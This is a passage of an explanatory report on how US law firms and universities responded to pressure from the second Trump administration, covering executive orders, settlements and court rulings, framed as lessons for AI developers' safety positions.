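# How law firms, universities, media companies and Big Tech accommodated the second Trump administration, and what it implies for AI developers' safety positions

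## How a president can reward and punish private institutions

The US president runs an executive branch that buys from private companies, pays for research at private universities, licenses broadcasters, reviews mergers, sets many tariffs and decides who may see classified information. Most of these powers involve discretion, because no statute can settle in advance which laboratory deserves a grant or which merger will hurt consumers. From January 2025 the second Trump administration used that discretion to bargain with institutions one at a time. It issued executive orders against law firms, froze research money at universities and threatened companies with tariffs, and often relented when the target agreed to terms. Many institutions agreed, some sued, and others offered gifts or policy changes before anyone had threatened them.

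An accommodation is a concession, payment, gift or policy change that a private institution makes to avoid punishment by the administration or win its favour. Transactional executive power is the government's side of this exchange, in which the president uses discretionary powers case by case and gets something in return from the party affected. A lever is any specific government power that can hurt or help an institution.

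Legal scholars were writing about this style of government in Trump's first term. *Transactional Administration* (2018), an article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, takes as its precedent the 2008 financial crisis, when the government rescued financial firms through individually negotiated deals. These deals let officials avoid publishing proposed rules for comment, compensating owners for property the state took, and giving shareholders their say. The article accepts this as necessary in a crisis but argues that it goes too far as a routine way of governing. Its suggested remedies include publicity, a waiting period before officials sign, and equal treatment of similar companies.

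The administration's defenders reply that its predecessors did the same. The National Association of Scholars' *Columbia and Beyond*, a sympathetic account of the university agreements, notes that the Education Department has for a generation imposed policy through "resolution agreements" with universities. Because such an agreement is technically voluntary, it needs no new statute or public comment. Even critics at Just Security concede that these techniques long predate the current presidency. The disagreement is over what happens before a university signs. Price, in *Constitutional Polarization and the Columbia Settlement*, observes that the administration skipped the procedures of civil-rights law and ended Columbia University's grants and contracts to pressure it to settle. The resulting agreement looks much like one that closes an ordinary investigation, but a university whose money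 has already stopped loses more each day it refuses to sign.

Trump claimed to *TIME* in April 2025 that he had made 200 deals (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Art of the Not-Quite Deal Is Now Hard to Ignore*, 2026). Colvin's *Donald Trump, CEO-in-Chief* (2026) describes one-on-one negotiation as a favourite tactic of the second term, so its use is not limited to crises.

Institutions have settled after a threat, sought favour before one, or sued, and their choice affects what anyone can later prove. Trump revoked an executive order against the law firm Paul Weiss after it promised, among other things, free legal work for causes he preferred, according to the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in support of four firms that sued. Such a settlement leaves a record of the order, the bargain and the date. A company that donates or drops a policy before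 any threat leaves much less evidence, and it may have wanted the change anyway. Whether its action counts as accommodation depends on motive, which outsiders usually have to infer from timing and terms. Only a lawsuit produces a ruling on whether the government acted lawfully.

The government has many of the same levers over AI companies, including frontier developers (those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic). A developer's safety position is a public view, contract term, internal rule or model behaviour meant to limit harm from AI, such as a clause that forbids customers from using a model for certain purposes. The government may dislike such a position as a customer or as a policymaker, and in 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier after a dispute over contract terms of this kind. Law firms, universities and media companies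 came under pressure earlier, so their experience is some of the best available evidence on which positions a developer can hold and with what consequences.

### The levers and who controls them

| Lever | Who controls it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Contracting officers in each department | Procurement law; suppliers can protest or sue |
| Research grants | The awarding agency, such as the National Institutes of Health, with money that Congress appropriates | Statutes and grant terms; civil-rights law requires a hearing and a report to Congress before a cut-off |
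| Security clearances | Federal agencies, under rules that the president sets | Very little judicial review of individual decisions |
| Merger and licence approvals | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) review mergers; the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves transfers of broadcast licences | The antitrust agencies must persuade a judge to block a merger; a buyer of stations needs the FCC's consent first |
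| Tariffs | The president, under powers that Congress delegated; the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative run the investigations | In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the 1977 emergency-powers act authorises no tariffs; other statutes still do |
| Export permits | The Commerce Department for advanced chips and similar goods, the State Department for arms | Congress exempted most Commerce export decisions from ordinary judicial review |
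| Investigations | The Justice Department, the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and departmental civil-rights offices | Courts rarely step in before the agency demands documents or brings a case |
| The president's private lawsuits | Trump himself, as a plaintiff with his own lawyers | The same rules as for any other plaintiff |

A president's leverage over an institution depends heavily on which side has to go to court. To stop a merger on antitrust grounds, the government must sue and persuade a judge, but an agency can freeze a university's grant immediately, and the university then has to sue to get the money back. Delay can have the same effect as refusal, because a merger agreement usually has an expiry date and a shipment of chips loses value in a warehouse. Delay is also harder to challenge, since the agency has made no decision that a court can easily review.

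The private lawsuits in the table put more pressure on companies when Trump also has official power over them. A president suing in his own name has no more legal power than any other litigant, but a media company that would otherwise fight a weak defamation claim may be less willing to do so while its merger is under review by an agency whose head answers to the plaintiff. The government can also use money it has already promised as leverage. In August 2025, the chipmaker Intel agreed to give the government 9.9% of its stock for $8.9 billion. *The Shareholder President*, a law-review article, notes that the funds came from commitments the government had already made to the company.

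### The June 2026 ruling on independent agencies

Congress designed several of the bodies in that table to be partly independent of the White House. The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three from one party, and its statute let a president remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, and Congress relied on the ruling to create dozens of similar commissions.

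In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the statutory grounds for removal and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. The majority counted all of this as executive power and concluded that the president must be able to fire the people who exercise it.

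Roberts also made the government's best argument, which is about accountability. He wrote that agencies outside the president's control are still subject to politics, tend to come under Congress's influence, and leave voters unsure whom to blame. An unelected commissioner with a fixed term can also abuse discretion, and voters can't remove them.

The ruling concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The agencies with similar protections include the National Labor Relations Board and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. But in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history. Some regulators never had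 the protection in writing. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, pointed out that the SEC's statute contains none and that its independence rested on custom.

Gorsuch's separate opinion agreed that the president may fire commissioners, but he worried about the power this gives the president, because Congress had let these agencies make rules and decide disputes as well as enforce the law. He wrote that a business out of favour with the White House might hold off an FCC investigation, but could then face an FTC rule against one of its long-standing practices, an in-house case at the workplace-safety agency, and a prosecution for a new crime that the SEC had defined. Congress could take back the powers it gave away by simple majority, but a president would probably veto the bill, so doing so may now require two-thirds of each chamber. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, described the old protections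 against firing commissioners as a guard against agencies that punish enemies and reward allies.

It is less clear how much the June 2026 ruling changed in practice. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service, Trump had dismissed dozens of officials from such commissions, and the Supreme Court had let removals stand during the litigation. A 2025 executive order had already extended White House review to the rules of many independent agencies. One of Gorsuch's examples of agency power, a warning from the FCC's chairman to broadcasters over a late-night host's remarks, dates from September 2025. For the bargains of 2025, the ruling mostly confirmed a loss of agency independence that had already happened. Its larger effect is that later presidents of either party will have the same control unless Congress adds obstacles. The research service mentions quorum rules and supermajority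 votes as possibilities, though these would make the commissions somewhat slower to act.

A president's order to a commissioner can be unlawful even if the president has the power to fire that commissioner, because the Bill of Rights still binds the agency. Most of the lawsuits in this field rely on the First Amendment.

### The legal rules

First Amendment retaliation is government punishment of a person or company because of protected speech or association. For example, a restaurant owner criticises the mayor at a public meeting, and a week later the mayor has the health department close the owner's kitchen, which passed inspection in the spring. Under a test the ACLU takes from the case law of the federal appeals court in Washington, a plaintiff must show that they engaged in protected expression, that the government responded with something harsh enough to deter a person of ordinary firmness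 from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. Causation is usually the main dispute, because officials seldom write down a forbidden motive and can often name a lawful one, such as a real hygiene violation. The law-firm orders are unusual because they list the firms' lawsuits and clients as grounds, though the Justice Department says Trump also had other, legitimate reasons.

Officials can also target a speaker indirectly by pressuring the companies the speaker needs. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but the distributors reasonably read the notices as threats and stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that the commission's actions violated the First Amendment.

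The modern example is *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), in which the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, New York's former insurance regulator. According to the NRA's complaint, Vullo told executives at Lloyd's of London in 2018 that her department would overlook unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed, and later paid a $5 million fine over the NRA policies. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Vullo could criticise the NRA and urge others to shun it, but she could not use her enforcement powers to make them do so, even though the NRA's insurance programmes broke New York law. The opinion treats a promise of leniency like a threat, which matters for any bargain in which the government offers relief. According to a Congressional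 Research Service summary, courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's tone and authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

The NRA won the rule but lost its case in July 2025, when the Second Circuit's *NRA v. Vullo* (2025) gave Vullo qualified immunity, which spares officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The court found the link between lawful-looking enforcement against an insurer and harm to the NRA's speech too "attenuated", as quoted in Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's second appeal on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Qualified immunity does not block an injunction, a court order that forbids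 or requires an action, so an institution that sues while a judge can still stop the pressure is in a stronger legal position than one that waits and seeks damages.

Government money raises a different problem, because nobody has a right to a grant. An unconstitutional condition is a requirement to give up a constitutional right in return for a government benefit. The leading modern case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (AOSI, 2013). Congress had funded groups fighting HIV abroad on condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution, which some groups feared would alienate the people they were trying to help. The Supreme Court struck down the condition, holding that Congress may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. The Court admitted that this line is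 hard to draw, because a government can always define its programme broadly enough to include the condition it wants. When the government is a buyer, it may also specify what it is buying, so a demand about the product is easier to defend than a demand about the seller's opinions.

Government contractors also have some protection. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas and criticised its governing board in print and at meetings, and the board ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a contractor from losing a contract in retaliation for speech, even when the government could have ended the contract for no reason at all. The government still wins if it would have ended the contract anyway, or if its interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. Judges give some deference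 to the government's view of its own interests. The Court limited its decision to existing commercial relationships and left open what a company can claim when it is bidding for its first contract.

Courts are most reluctant to intervene over security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer lost his job because the Navy denied him a clearance, partly because of his criminal record. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing his appeal could not second-guess the denial, because predicting who might betray a secret is a judgement for the executive branch and nobody has a right to a clearance. The Justice Department now argues that *Egan* bars any review of the clearance suspensions in the law-firm orders. The ACLU answers, as four district courts did, that *Egan* covers judgements about individuals and leaves courts free to hear constitutional challenges to a general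 policy. A judge could not then overrule an agency that considers one analyst a risk because of his foreign debts, but could hear a claim that the agency denies clearances to all Catholics. If the government's reading prevails, a president could withdraw clearances from a whole company because of what it said, and no court could review the reason.

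## Executive orders against law firms, and the deals made to avoid them

In March and April 2025 Trump signed executive orders against five large American law firms, mostly because they had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. Paul Weiss negotiated and got its order withdrawn a week later. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and all four won in the trial courts. Eight more firms made deals with the White House without receiving an order. All these firms faced much the same threat within a few weeks, which allows an unusually direct comparison between settling and suing.

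### The order against Perkins Coie

Perkins Coie, a firm of about 1,200 lawyers, represented Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016. Its lawyers hired Fusion GPS, the research company behind a dossier on Trump's supposed ties to Russia. In 2020 the firm's clients defeated all but one of the Trump campaign's election challenges, and in February 2025 the firm sued the government on behalf of transgender service members. Trump signed the order against the firm on 6 March 2025 in front of television cameras and called its conduct "weaponization against a political opponent". Judge Beryl Howell (2025) reviewed each section of the order and struck it down in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

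Trump first declared that the firm was dishonest and dangerous and discriminated by race against its own staff. On that basis, he told agencies to suspend the security clearances of everyone who worked there, pending a review, and to stop providing the firm with government goods and services, such as secure rooms for handling classified material. Only about 24 of the firm's 2,500 employees, including two military reservists, held clearances, and none of them had worked on the Fusion GPS matter.

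The personnel section did more damage. In it, Trump told agency heads to limit Perkins Coie's access to federal buildings, limit their staff's dealings with its lawyers, and hire no one from the firm without a waiver. Most of the firm's clients need lawyers who can talk to federal agencies. The day after Trump signed the order, an official refused to let Perkins Coie lawyers attend a scheduled meeting, and the client, who had paid the firm more than $1 million, hired someone else.

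But the section on contracts posed the most serious threat. Every government contractor would have to disclose any business it did with Perkins Coie, even business unrelated to its government work. Agencies would then review those companies' contracts and, as far as the law allowed, terminate any for which the firm had done any service. The firm's fifteen largest clients brought in almost a quarter of its revenue, and all of them held federal contracts or subcontracts. Such a company can change law firms far more easily than it can replace the Pentagon as a customer. On the day of the signing, a client of seven years withdrew its litigation before a federal agency from the firm. The next day, a contractor that Perkins Coie had represented for 35 years hired other lawyers for two cases, and a client since 2018 withdrew all its work.

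A law firm can't easily solve this problem by suing. Perkins Coie went to court on 11 March, and Judge Howell suspended most of the order the next day, but no judge can order a client to come back. The pressure on clients also continued after the ruling. According to Howell, the government at first failed to tell most agencies to withdraw the disclosure requests they had sent to contractors, and she had to clarify her order a week later. In the memo it finally sent to all agencies, the government repeated the phrase "dishonest and dangerous" and said the court was wrong.

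One section applied to the whole industry, directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against job discrimination, to review hiring at "large, influential, or industry leading" firms. In an 11-page letter on 17 March, the commission's acting chair asked Perkins Coie for up to a decade of hiring records, and other large firms received similar letters. The review gave even firms that had never represented a Democrat in an election case a reason to negotiate.

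### The nine deals

Trump signed his order against Paul Weiss on 14 March, two days after Howell had blocked most of the one against Perkins Coie. The order singled out Mark Pomerantz, a former partner who had left to help Manhattan prosecutors investigate Trump. The firm's chairman, Brad Karp, met Trump at the White House. Trump announced an agreement on 20 March and revoked the order the next day. Techdirt's *Paul Weiss's Shameful Surrender Makes Every Lawyer There Complicit* (2025) argues, as many lawyers did at the time, that the firm gave in just after a competitor had shown it could win. Karp told his colleagues that the order could have destroyed the firm, because clients might leave a firm that the administration disliked even if it won its case. Perkins Coie's first week suggests that this fear was reasonable.

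Skadden Arps settled before Trump had issued an order against it. Its leader, Jeremy London, told staff that the firm had learned an order was coming over its free legal work and diversity programmes (Fortune, 2025). Trump announced the deal on 28 March, the same day two more judges blocked most of the orders against Jenner & Block and WilmerHale. Seven more firms settled over the next two weeks, on the following terms ("DEI" is short for diversity, equity and inclusion).

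| Firm | Announced in 2025 | Free legal work pledged | Other promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Weiss | 20 March | $40 million | Political neutrality in choosing clients and staff; no DEI policies |
| Skadden Arps | 28 March | $100 million | Merit-based hiring; fellowships for lawyers working on the agreed causes |
| Willkie Farr & Gallagher | 1 April | $100 million | Changes to hiring and personnel policies |
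| Milbank | 2 April | $100 million | Much the same as Willkie |
| Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, A&O Shearman, Simpson Thacher & Bartlett | 11 April | $125 million each | No DEI in hiring; equal treatment of applicants whatever their politics, including former Trump officials |
| Cadwalader, Wickersham & Taft | 11 April | At least $100 million | Similar terms on causes and hiring |

The deals totaled $940 million, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Five more big law firms reach deals with Trump* (2025), a reprint from *The New York Times*. The ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, noted that the amounts rose as more firms signed. The later firms were among the richest in the country, which may explain part of the increase. The firms that settled in April committed more than Paul Weiss had, even though judges had by then largely blocked three of the orders.

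The causes Trump named were hard to object to, including help for veterans, the fight against antisemitism and "fairness in our justice system", the last of which could describe almost any case. His social media posts are the main public record of the terms, and the firms' descriptions differ from them. In a letter to Willkie, Democrats in Congress described the deal as money and policy changes in return for a promise not to issue an order (Members of Congress, 2025). The White House said instead that Willkie had "proactively reached out", and the firm's chairman said the terms matched its existing views, as quoted by the conservative site The Post Millennial. More than a year and a half later, no complete, signed set of agreements is public.

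Veteran lawyers told Michigan Public (2025) that the deals did not appear to be legally valid. A contract needs reasonably definite terms and free consent, and a court might find neither here. Suing to enforce a deal would also embarrass either side. In practice, the government would enforce a deal by issuing a new executive order, so the weakness of the contracts doesn't protect the firms much.

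### Who chooses the work, and how much of it the firms have done

Trump and the firms disagreed almost at once about who would choose the work. In April 2025 he told coal miners at the White House that the firms would help their industry with leasing, and said he would also use them in tariff negotiations, according to the ABA Journal's *After 4 BigLaw firms reach deals with Trump*. The firms told Congress otherwise. AlterNet's *'Complete independence'* quotes a letter in which A&O Shearman wrote that its agreement did not "call for, or permit" the administration to pick its clients or cases. Above the Law (2025), a legal news site that is scathing about the deals, pointed out that a firm has a limited budget for free work, so committing $125 million to one set of causes leaves less for all the others, even if the firm chooses every client itself.

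For several months the firms seemed to have given up little. The ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals?* found in late summer 2025 that some were reluctant to take on conservative causes and some were handling cases against the administration. But four of the firms (Paul Weiss, Kirkland, Skadden and Simpson Thacher) had been asked to work for the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Law Firm Deals at Issue as Watchdog Sues DOJ for Details*. By December the White House was struggling to get some firms to honour their promises, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in AlterNet's *'Completely lost the leverage'*. The report linked this to the victories of the firms that had sued. If so, the four firms that sued also helped the nine that had settled.

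The only detailed figures come from Kirkland. On 5 November 2026, two days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the firm told three Democratic lawmakers that it had done about 6,491 hours of free work for the government, worth $11.8 million, according to The Dispute Index's *Kirkland & Ellis free legal work for the Trump administration* (2026). That is about $1,800 an hour. Dominican Republic Post's *Democrats say law firm gave $11.8m worth of service to Trump administration* (2026), reprinted from Al Jazeera, gives the breakdown: about $4 million for the Commerce Department, $2.2 million for the Defense Department, $2 million for an agency that finances projects abroad, $1.6 million for the Postal Service, and $1.8 million for an investment entity set up under a trade deal with Japan. None of this work went to the usual recipients of free legal help, who are people and charities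 that cannot afford a lawyer.

Kirkland valued its free work for outside clients on causes from Trump's list at a further $18.7 million, according to Marc Elias in *Big Law sold out to save itself*. Elias has a stake in the dispute, since he led Perkins Coie's election practice and Trump has attacked him by name, but he takes the figure from the news channel MS NOW. After 19 months, the two sums come to about $30 million, a quarter of the firm's pledge. The whole pledge is under 2% of Kirkland's 2024 revenue of about $8.8 billion, so if the firm lost anything more significant than money, it was some of its independence.

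The evidence on that point is mixed. Kirkland says it kept the right to refuse work, and it declined when the administration asked it to help with the legal fight over renaming Washington's Kennedy Center and to represent a veterans' group that supported a triumphal arch Trump wanted to build. There is no sign that Trump punished the firm for refusing. But the requests show that the administration treated the firm as a resource it could call on. Shortly after the deals, an official had told *The New York Times* that the White House had made no direct requests on behalf of any particular person or group, according to the ABA Journal's *BigLaw firms defend pro bono deals with Trump*.

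The government may also be breaking the law by accepting the free work. The Antideficiency Act generally forbids federal agencies from accepting voluntary services, because Congress is supposed to control the size of government through its spending decisions. The law professor Zachary Price says Kirkland's work violates the spirit of the act, while the firm says the act does not apply, according to The Dispute Index. In November 2026 the lawmakers asked nine other firms for similar records (they count ten firms with agreements, one more than Trump announced). Most had not given substantive answers to earlier letters. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas once the new Congress meets in January 2027.

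### The dispute of July 2026

Several of the deals went through Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who held no government job. The ABA, which had sued the White House in 2025 over its treatment of law firms, demanded Epshteyn's communications as evidence. The Justice Department asked the judge to reject the demand. In July 2026 it also subpoenaed the nine firms with deals and the four that had sued, seeking all their communications with Epshteyn and any about how the deals were being carried out. Mike Masnick's *Paul Weiss stories*, on Techdirt, quotes a *New York Times* report that the aim was to put the firms' leaders under the same pressure as Epshteyn, presumably so that they would help get the ABA's demand thrown out.

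Some of the firms with deals feared that opposing the subpoenas would bring the executive orders they had made those deals to avoid, according to one of the newspaper's sources. Howell had observed in May 2025 that the published terms seemed only to "forestall, rather than eliminate" the threat. The government can be held in contempt for ignoring a court's injunction, but a firm with a deal has no comparable protection, because Trump gave up none of his powers.

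The Justice Department has asked the judge in the ABA's lawsuit to remove Susman Godfrey, one of the four firms that had sued, as the ABA's counsel, arguing that the firm's lawyers might have to testify, according to Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case*. Cadwalader has merged with Hogan Lovells, a firm without a deal, and Hogan Lovells says the promises in Cadwalader's deal do not bind the merged firm.

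### Four rulings against the orders

Howell ruled for Perkins Coie on 2 May 2025, John Bates for Jenner & Block on 23 May, Richard Leon for WilmerHale on 27 May and Loren AliKhan for Susman Godfrey on 27 June. George W. Bush had appointed Bates and Leon, Obama had appointed Howell and Biden had appointed AliKhan. All four judges found that the order before them violated the First Amendment and permanently blocked it.

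Retaliation was the easiest claim to prove because Trump had put his reasons in writing. Perkins Coie gave the court about twenty of his public statements about the firm and its former lawyers, going back to 2017, and the government did not dispute that they were genuine. The orders against Jenner and WilmerHale cited their ties to lawyers from Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Bates added that the orders also raised a separation-of-powers problem, since courts can review the government's actions only when somebody sues, and a president who frightens lawyers away from suing him weakens the courts.

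Howell granted summary judgment (a ruling without trial, because the material facts were not in dispute) on eight of Perkins Coie's nine claims. Besides retaliation, she found that the order punished the firm for its viewpoint and that forcing contractors to reveal their dealings with it violated the First Amendment. She also found that the order violated the clients' right to counsel, because lawyers who may not enter government buildings or speak to the officials in charge cannot represent their clients properly. She ruled that the order denied the firm due process, since Trump had declared it guilty of misconduct and penalized it without giving it notice of the charges or a chance to answer them. Howell also found the order unconstitutionally vague and a denial of equal protection. She did not need to decide the ninth claim, that Trump had taken over the work of a court.

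The Paul Weiss deal became evidence against the government, which helped the firms that sued. The government had treated the firm's lawyers as a danger to national security on 14 March, but it had withdrawn the order by 21 March. Howell noted that Paul Weiss had promised free work and changes to its hiring, which had nothing to do with protecting secrets, and concluded that security was not a plausible explanation for the clearance clauses. The same reasoning could apply to any threat that the government justifies on security grounds and then withdraws in return for something unrelated.

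### The government's case, and the appeal

The Justice Department begins its defence of the order with Perkins Coie's conduct. The department filed the 306-page report of John Durham, a special counsel who had examined the origins of the Russia investigation, and argued that the president's findings about the firm are government speech, which he is as free to publish as any other politician. Some of those findings have a factual basis. Lawyers at the firm hired Fusion GPS, and in 2021 a federal appeals court fined three former Perkins Coie lawyers a total of $8,700 over a duplicate filing in a voting case. But the lawyers who hired Fusion GPS had left the firm at least three years before the order, and a jury acquitted another former partner, whom Durham had prosecuted for lying to the FBI.

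The department's argument about discrimination is stronger. Perkins Coie had adopted the "Mansfield Rule", under which women, racial minorities, gay and transgender lawyers and lawyers with disabilities must make up at least 30% of the candidates for senior posts. It is fair to ask whether such a target breaks civil-rights law, and Congress created the EEOC to investigate questions of that kind. But the commission can do so without an executive order, and no civil-rights statute lets the government punish an employer by questioning its customers.

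The department also argued that the lawsuit was premature because it challenged things the order might never do. Trump had told agencies to act only as far as the law permitted, and they had not yet issued their guidance on access to buildings. The department added that Perkins Coie had not shown that it held any government contracts of its own. The firm answered that its clients were already leaving. When Howell asked whether the firm's lawyers could still call or email officials, the government's lawyer could not confirm that they could, because each agency head would decide.

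On 2 March 2026 the government asked to withdraw its appeals, which a WilmerHale spokesperson called "clearly the right" decision in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms Targeted in Orders*. It changed its mind the next day. On 6 March it filed its defence of all four orders, according to Law360's *Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr LLP v. Executive Office*, and the appeals court let the case continue. A group of conservative organisations filed a brief supporting the government, arguing that Perkins Coie had "unclean hands" because of its part in the Russia affair.

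Three judges heard the case on 14 May 2026, together with that of Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer whose own security clearance Trump had revoked. The Justice Department's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, focused on security clearances and argued that courts have no authority to review the president's decisions about them. When the judges tested how far this went, Kambli said courts could not review a revocation whatever the reason for it, even if the reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*.

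That answer is consistent, though it sounds extreme. If courts may ask about motive, every official who loses a clearance can allege an improper motive, and judges will end up examining intelligence files to decide who is right. If courts may not ask, only Congress or the voters could stop a president from selling clearances. The four trial judges avoided this choice by treating the suspensions as a general policy rather than as judgements about individuals.

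The government had a harder time defending the rest of the orders. It argued that the case involved only "commercial association", a business relationship between a firm and its clients, which gets less First Amendment protection than membership of a political group. According to Zac Morgan's *Perkins Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument* (2026), Paul Clement, a former solicitor general who argued for the firms, replied that the distinction did not help the government here, whatever its merits elsewhere. Morgan's organisation had filed a brief for the firms. Stephen Gillers, a legal ethics expert at New York University, also found Clement more persuasive. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) concluded that the Justice Department had made little progress.

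The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. It could keep the sections on clients and buildings blocked but allow the president to suspend clearances. That would be a small loss for Perkins Coie but would matter far more to a company whose main business is classified work.

### What happened to the firms, and to the cases they avoided

The firms that sued took the greater risk. Leon wrote that WilmerHale faced "crippling losses" and that "its very survival" was at stake, as quoted by ProPublica. All four firms that sued survived, and some business moved to them. In April 2025 Microsoft moved a case from Simpson Thacher, which had just made a deal, to Jenner & Block.

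Paul Weiss lost several of its best-known litigators. Karen Dunn, Bill Isaacson, Jessica Phillips and Jeannie Rhee left in May 2025 to start their own firm, and Damian Williams, the former chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, moved to Jenner soon afterwards. Some of these departures may not have been protests, since partners at large firms often change jobs.

The deals did not visibly hurt the firms as businesses. Bloomberg Law saw "little outward sign" of an effect on their operations nearly five months after the first deal, and the legal commentator David Lat said in mid-2026 that things had not turned out badly for the firms. Brian Ballard, a lobbyist who represented Kirkland and Simpson Thacher in resolving the investigations of their hiring, predicted this. He argued in Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Lobbyist Defends Big Law White House Deals as 'Smart'* (2025) that a firm whose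 clients need things from the government is better off if it can work with that government.

The firms' different businesses also limit what a comparison of the two groups can show. Kirkland, Latham and Simpson Thacher earn much of their money from mergers and private equity, where clients care a great deal about regulators' goodwill. Susman Godfrey only litigates, and its clients hire it to fight. Even good revenue figures for both groups would not show how Kirkland would have done if it had sued, or Susman if it had settled.

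The deals may have most affected people who were not party to them. Lat reports that the largest firms are mostly missing from the many lawsuits against the administration's policies. In Trump's first term, they supplied free lawyers for challenges to his travel ban and to the separation of migrant families. *DEI and Pro Bono Crumble as Trump Bulldozes Big Law* (David Brown, 2025) reports that by August 2025 people with cases in sensitive areas such as immigration were struggling to find free lawyers, particularly at the most profitable firms. One lawyer who filed a brief in support of Perkins Coie told the court that whether to file one could now be "a career ending decision".

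Some firms with deals have nevertheless gone to court against the administration, as The Law Reporters' *Law Firms that Cut Deals With Trump Now Battling his Administration* describes, and the agreements do not appear to forbid it. So the retreat probably comes more from caution than from any promise to Trump. Such caution also affects firms that never negotiated with him, and it is very hard to measure because a firm that turns down an asylum seeker or a civil-rights group does not have to give a reason. The four injunctions protect the firms that won them, but no court can order a different firm to take a case.

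## Research funding freezes and university agreements

Trump put pressure on law firms mainly through their clients. Universities were more exposed because the government pays for much of their research and could stop. In 2025 the government froze funding at Columbia, Harvard and several others, on the grounds that they had tolerated antisemitism during protests over the war in Gaza, discriminated by race, or let transgender women compete in women's sport. *Tracking the Trump administration's deals with colleges* (Unglesbee, Spitalniak and Schwartz, 2025), a regularly updated tracker, lists seven universities that had signed agreements with the administration by October 2026. Harvard sued, won in the trial court, and is waiting for a ruling on the government's appeal.

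### How officials stopped the money

Federal agencies pay for research one project at a time. A professor sends a proposal to an agency such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), outside scientists score it, and the agency awards a grant to the university, which employs the staff and accounts for the spending. Most grants last several years, and the agency renews them annually without a new competition. The university usually pays the bills first and claims the money back, so a laboratory depends on the agency routinely approving renewals and reimbursements.

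Officials can interrupt federal research funding at several points. They cancelled about $400 million of Columbia's grants in March 2025. According to Columbia's *Resolution Agreement Frequently Asked Questions*, they also stopped reimbursing work on grants they had not cancelled, held up renewals and made the university's researchers ineligible for new awards. Columbia's *Resolution of Federal Investigations and Restoration of the University’s Research Funding* (2025), a letter from its acting president, says that most of the university's $1.3 billion in annual federal funding was on hold.

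The usual legal basis for such a cut-off is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Agencies have long read it to cover harassment of Jewish students. Before ending funding over a violation, an agency must warn the university and try to get it to comply voluntarily. If that fails, the agency must offer a hearing, make a formal finding, limit the cut to the programme where it found the violation, report to Congress and wait 30 days. Agencies have rarely completed this process, because universities nearly always settle first.

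Federal officials began cutting Columbia's grants before they made a finding against the university. They announced a review of its grants and contracts on 3 March 2025 and began ending grants four days later. On 22 May, eleven weeks after the first cancellations, the health department announced that Columbia had violated Title VI, according to the chronology in Waugh's *Case* (2025), an entry in a civil-rights litigation database.

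Haley Van Erem, a former Justice Department lawyer assigned to the university antisemitism investigations in 2025, alleged in August 2026 that the administration had decided their results in advance. By her account, officials first sent the lawyers to look into antisemitism at medical-school graduations, pointing them to a *New York Post* story, and then widened the inquiries at Columbia and Brown to cover each entire university (ABC News' *Whistleblower alleges political pressure, lack of evidence in antisemitism probes targeting schools* (2026)). She also alleges that officials pushed Brown to settle without enough evidence of a violation, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Trump admin pushed for settlement despite lacking evidence in Brown Title VI* (2026). The Justice Department says it stands behind the integrity of its investigations. Van Erem left in May 2025, before any university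 had signed a full agreement, so her first-hand account covers the investigations but not the final bargaining.

### Columbia's agreement

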